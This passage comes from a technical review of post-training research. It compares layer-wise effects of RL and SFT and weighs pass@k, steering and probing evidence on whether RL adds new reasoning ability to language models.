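| 32B | 29% | 32% (second and third) | 25% | – |

For the 7B model, Zhao and colleagues call the best block "upper-middle", but by their own numbering it is the second from the input, between 20% and 40% of the way up. Their finding is better evidence for not training the blocks at either end than for training a particular block in the middle.

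Putting the same number of parameters into a fifth of the layers gives each layer's LoRA matrices a higher rank, so this setup differs from training all the layers in rank as well as in which layers are trained. Comparing one block of layers with another is fairer, and the middle still did better than the ends.

The scores are puzzling because the best 32B model solved fewer problems than the best 7B model, and all of the models did much worse than the fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B in Ye and colleagues' study, which solved 57.7%. If the training or the scoring suppressed abilities the models already had, training the middle blocks could have given better scores because it did less damage. Comparing each score with the untuned model's on the same test would help separate learning from damage.

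Dividing OLMo2-13B more finely, into ten blocks, gave a similar curve on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Accuracy was 45.0% for the first block, 47.7% for the fifth and 38.2% for the last. If the task was to classify each statement as toxic or not, guessing would score about 50%, so this curve would be poor evidence of where a model learns best.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that training the middle blocks protects what the model learned in pretraining. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text. On prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following test, perplexity was 14.54 after training the third and fourth blocks, 14.65 after training the last block and 14.70 after training all the layers. These differences are about 1%, so the middle blocks had at most a slight advantage.

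In the block experiments, as in the one-layer RL results, the middle layers generally did better than those at either end. This also fits Harada and colleagues' finding that gains from SFT correlate with weight changes in the middle layers. But the block experiments are weaker evidence than the RL study, because the swaps had almost no effect and the LoRA scores were so low.

### Why one middle layer can be enough

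Full training changes every layer, and after SFT the hidden states differ most near the output. Neither fact conflicts with one middle layer being enough. Suppose the model needs to change its output by 1 unit, and three layers can each help. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the changes to a lower, a middle and an upper layer, let

output change = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

Changing the middle layer has twice as much effect as changing either of the others by the same amount. Gradient descent changes each layer in proportion to its effect, so full training changes the lower, middle and upper layers by 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. No particular layer had to change, because any one of them could have produced the whole effect alone, with a change of 1 in the lower or upper layer or 1/2 in the middle layer.

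All three layers would have a contribution of 1 with unlimited training, but the middle layer would look best after limited training because it learns faster. Under plain gradient descent, a layer trained alone closes the gap at a speed that depends on the square of its effect. By the time the middle layer had closed 90% of the gap, either of the others would have closed only 44%. Some of the advantage that Zhang, Hu and colleagues found for middle layers could therefore reflect how quickly they learn, or how well the learning rate suits them, rather than what they can learn.

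The example assumes that the effects of different layers add up. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives some evidence that this is roughly true for RL. The study compared fine-tuned models with linear approximations, which treat the effect of each weight change as proportional to its size. For models trained with RL on mathematics, code and instruction following, the approximation gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the real model, but it was far less accurate for SFT models. However, if one layer has to produce the whole gain alone, its weights must change more than they would in full training, and the approximation may fail for changes that large.

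In this example, full training produces two thirds of the output change through the middle layer, but layer contribution would not show this. Researchers could measure this share in a real model by copying one layer's change from the fully trained model into the base model, as Song and colleagues did with attention matrices after distillation. If RL's effects are close to additive, mismatches between old and new layers should be less of a problem than after SFT.

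A middle layer may have more effect because of its position. The last layer can influence the rest of an answer only through the token the model writes next. The lowest layers act before the model has computed much about the problem. A middle layer can use what the layers below it have computed, and the layers above it can use what it adds, for the current token and, through attention, for later ones.

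Consistent with this account, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports that training small models with RL on logic problems changed which features dominated in the middle layers, while the late layers represented the decision. The measurements were taken at the last token of the prompt, so they would miss anything that happened only while the model was writing its reasoning.

Training only a middle layer could still make the last layer's hidden states differ most from the base model's, because the residual stream carries changes to later layers. Comparing a model trained this way with a fully trained one, layer by layer on the same text, would show how much of the difference in the late layers' hidden states comes from training those layers.

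## Whether post-training adds ability or brings out what was there

Training one middle layer can recover most of RL's gain, but that doesn't show what the layer has learned. The trained model may solve problems that the base model could not solve at all, or it may find on its first attempt a solution that the base model would have found on its fiftieth. Researchers usually try to separate these possibilities by giving the base and trained models many attempts at each problem.

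### Pass@k and the case against new ability

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected score on that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. RL has raised pass@1 from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model's expected score is 96% and the RL model's is 50%.

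Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL models scored higher than their starting models at one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one RL run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. The team concludes that RL trains a model to sample more efficiently from solutions the base model already reaches, and that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve.

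A base model given hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly. To check, the team examined the reasoning on the GSM8K problems that each model solved in under 5% of attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its problems, and the RL model did so for 23. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's score, at least on school mathematics.

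Their evidence that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model is weaker. They sampled 16 RL answers to each of two AIME problems and found that the answers had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can be low even when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. If a 1,000-token answer has 990 tokens with probability 0.9 and ten with probability 0.001, its perplexity is 1.19, compared with 1.11 if every token had probability 0.9. The base model would sample all ten unlikely tokens only about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

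RL also makes a model's choices less random, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the narrowing. When the team raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Adding a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities made pass@128 much worse and left pass@1 about the same.

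Distillation had the opposite effect. A distilled 7B model scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, looked for the reason in the variety of solutions. They sampled 256 answers per problem, grouped those with similar text and counted the groups. The table gives the average counts per problem for 1.5B models.

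| Model | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AMC, right | AMC, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 15.1 | 52.3 |
| RL | 3.3 | 46.1 | 8.0 | 21.0 |
| Distilled | 22.2 | 82.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Distilled, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 7.6 |

A model that gives more right answers will tend to have more groups of them, which probably explains some of the increase in groups after distillation. It can't explain the drop after RL, because RL made right answers more common. But the answers were grouped by overlapping strings of characters, so the number of groups partly reflects differences in wording rather than in method.

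Neither study says anything about layers. Yue and colleagues compared outputs, and Matsutani and colleagues analysed the text with a separate language model.

### What a limited number of attempts can show

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so any base model would eventually write any solution, given enough attempts. "The base model can't solve this" therefore always means that it didn't within k attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts, 128 or 1,024. An RL model can likewise seem unable to solve a problem that it still sometimes solves. If RL lowers the success rate on a problem to 0.1%, the model will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

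Results from late 2026 still show narrowing, but often by small amounts. *What Broke & Why* reports that RL raised a 14B model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. The newly solved problems are evidence against a strict limit set by the base model, but some of this turnover is luck. A problem with a success rate of 0.3% has about a 54% chance of being solved in 256 attempts, so two tests of the same model would often give different results for it. Testing the base model twice would show how much turnover to expect from chance alone.

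One reply to Yue and colleagues is that RL needs more time. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained a model with RL for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the longer training kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but progress reached a plateau on others. Matsutani and colleagues point out that ProRL started from a distilled model, so the final model's abilities come from both distillation and RL.

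The survey suggests that many of the conflicting results depend on how well the base model already fits the task. In November 2026, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* still called the question debated, but offered a similar explanation. On familiar problems, RL mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Training on hard problems extends what the model can solve, but if it goes on too long, the model forgets how to solve easier ones, which can hide the gain in an overall score.

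### Experiments with a known training history

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data most base models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell what RL added. Several teams have avoided this problem by training small models themselves.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic word problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve. On new problems of this length, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. They then applied RL to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Pass@128 rose on these and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. They conclude that RL adds ability when the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", difficult but not out of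 reach.

This study also addresses a second reply to Yue and colleagues, that researchers should score the reasoning as well as the answer. It counted a solution only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't explain the gains. Wen and colleagues argued for stricter scoring in 2025, and later papers disagree about what their results mean. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite the results as evidence of gains beyond pretraining, while Matsutani and colleagues list Wen and colleagues among those who think RL only brings out existing ability.

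Pretraining also determined whether RL could carry a skill into a new setting, such as from problems about zoo animals to problems about schools. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, RL failed to transfer the skill. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although pretraining had included only two-operation problems in that setting. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, in line with what Runwal and colleagues found in much larger models. The study did not examine the models' layers.

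In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model whose every written step they could classify. They pretrained it on chains of simple replacements, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a particular letter within 256 tokens. In the two hardest groups, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the RL model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several replacements into one step, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". These merged steps were valid and never appeared as single steps in pretraining.

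The hard problems were hard mainly because the one-at-a-time solution didn't fit into 256 tokens. With more tokens, the base model might have solved many of them that way. So RL taught a new procedure, but not necessarily the ability to solve problems that the old procedure couldn't. The team found a similar result when a pretrained 4B Qwen model learned to simplify logic circuits, so the effect is less likely to be specific to an artificial language.

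They also compared RL with fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. Fine-tuning improved the model faster at first and then levelled off. It copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to be harmless. GRPO also learns from failures, so if an invalid step appears in half the successes and three quarters of the failures, GRPO makes it rarer, while fine-tuning still trains on it. The analysis covers only the written steps, not the layers that produced them.

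#### Chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on human chess games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL to reward them for solving puzzles. In chess, they could list every legal move and estimate how likely the model was to choose it before and after RL.

RL sharpened existing preferences on average, but a formula for pure sharpening fitted the changes only moderately well. The formula raises every probability to the same power and rescales, which never changes the order of the moves. With a power of 2, for example, moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. The power that fitted best varied widely between positions.

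On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the SFT model already ranked first. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that was already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This helps explain why pass@1 rose consistently while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

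A move with a probability below 5% can still turn up in repeated sampling. At 4%, it will appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so some of these "discoveries" would already count towards pass@16 before RL. The study shows that RL can change how a model ranks possible moves, which is more than sharpening. It doesn't show that the correct moves were new to the model, or which layers caused the change in ranking.

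### Why easy problems matter

Outcome-based RL can reinforce only what the model sometimes does. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove a precise version of this for a transformer with one simplified attention layer. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, plus a starting point. The model must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point, and it may write intermediate points first. The reward depends only on whether it names the right end.

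If enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain, RL leads the model to follow the links one by one, and it can then solve longer examples than it trained on. The model could also earn the reward by moving back and forth along the right chain until it reached the end, but training favours the direct route. If these easier examples are too rare, the model hardly changes, even if training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

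Long random walks are difficult to learn from because where they end depends very little on where they began. Suppose an untrained model has a 25% chance of jumping to the other chain at each step. After one step, it has a 75% chance of being on the right chain. After ten, that chance falls to 50.05%, so the reward is almost random and gives very little information about which steps were good. This also fits the controlled experiments, where RL worked best on problems that the model could already sometimes solve.

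A one-layer model can't show where learning happens in a deep network. But the paper also proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers, however large that number is, can solve every version of the task without writing out intermediate steps.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares RL with SFT in another one-layer transformer. One of the tasks is parity, the product of certain inputs that are each 1 or −1. The model has to learn which inputs to multiply, and it multiplies them in pairs over several steps.

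Their RL rewards each step that is correct given what the model wrote before it. Suppose the model should first write −1 but writes 1, and must then multiply its result by 1. This RL rewards writing 1 as the second step, because 1 × 1 = 1. One version of SFT also lets the model continue from its own mistake, but it compares the second step with the official solution, which has −1 there, so it penalises a correct multiplication. In the proof, the model learns the whole chain in one update with this RL but needs one update per step with this SFT.

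However, ordinary SFT always gives the model the correct earlier steps, and with these the model also learns the whole chain at once. RL that rewards only the final answer gets very little useful signal on parity. The kind of feedback at each step matters more here than whether the method is RL or SFT. The proof covers only a one-layer model, so it doesn't show where in a deeper network either method acts.

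### Steering a base model at chosen moments

If the base model already has the skills, researchers should be able to bring them out without changing its weights. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tried this with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards that behavior.

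The base model then writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. When the two models would choose different next tokens, the program uses the reasoning model's hidden state to select a category and adds that category's vector to the base model's hidden state. Otherwise, the base model continues as usual. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved by three pairs that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B.

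| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for the four RL models. The paper reports 11% for distillation, but its four distilled models average about 8%, and including QwQ-32B raises the average to 11%. The difference between RL and distillation is large either way, and the 32B pairs show that neither base model size nor gap size explains it.

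Venhoff and colleagues also ran random controls, which Shi and colleagues had not done when they amplified features in base models. In two RL pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

The result is good evidence that the base models can easily be made to show the RL models' behaviors. It gives less support to the stronger claim that base models "know how to reason," because the program consults the reasoning model at every token, and each disagreement between the two models marks a place where the base model may be about to go wrong. Training also fitted the vectors to the reasoning model's choice of tokens, so they could contain some of what that model learned from RL. The small gain for distilled models could mean that distillation creates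 new skills, or, as the team acknowledges, that this kind of vector can't capture what changed. Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction suggests that distillation reuses at least some of what the base model already has.

The team added all the vectors at about 37% of the model's depth, a depth they chose based on earlier work. The experiment therefore shows that a change at this depth can be enough, but not that RL made its changes there.

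### Following the layers through an RL run

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, offer more direct evidence about layers. They tested 13 checkpoints from one RL run of OLMo-2-1B, a 16-layer model, on school mathematics. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128.

The researchers inserted arithmetic mistakes into correct solutions and trained new probes at each checkpoint to detect them. They then repeated the test on five of the checkpoints, at every layer and at the embedding below the first layer. The probes worked best around layer 6, with an AUC of 0.98, and their performance varied with depth in nearly the same way at each checkpoint. At 16 of the 17 levels, the differences between checkpoints were within the noise.

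Another probe, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached an AUC of 0.93 at the final answer but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Because the probe detected a change at the answer, its weak result at the reasoning steps is less likely to be due to an insensitive method. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RL changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents errors.

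However, the first checkpoint comes from step 200, so the study doesn't cover what happened before then. Runwal and colleagues found that RL moves the weights away from their starting point mostly in the first few hundred steps. Accuracy also rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement for a change in the layers to explain. And because a new probe was trained each time, the signal for an error could have moved to a different direction without affecting the probes' scores.

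### Accuracy can rise after the representations settle

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) shows in a simpler setting that a model can keep improving while its main representations barely change. Park trained small transformers from scratch on questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data identified the cities only by code numbers and did not include their coordinates. In a model trained on questions about angles, a linear probe could soon recover the cities' locations, and the representations were essentially fixed after about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept rising.

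This was ordinary next-token training with no post-training stage, so it is only an analogy for RL. It shows that a model can still learn while the arrangement of its hidden states stays stable, perhaps because later layers are still learning to use that arrangement. Park did not test that explanation, and smaller changes in directions the probe doesn't measure could also contribute.

Park compared layers between models trained on entirely different tasks. In layers 4 to 6, average similarity (CKA) levelled off at about 0.85 once each model was trained on two or three tasks, while layer 3 kept becoming more similar as the number of tasks grew. This shows which layers come to share a map across models, but it doesn't show which layers improved the models' accuracy after the map had formed.

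Fine-tuning could add new places to the map, but the model could not always use them in other tasks. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and introduced 100 invented cities through one task at a time. When the model learned the cities from questions about angles, it could also use them in the other tasks to a significant degree, but when it learned them from questions about distance, it could use them only for distances.
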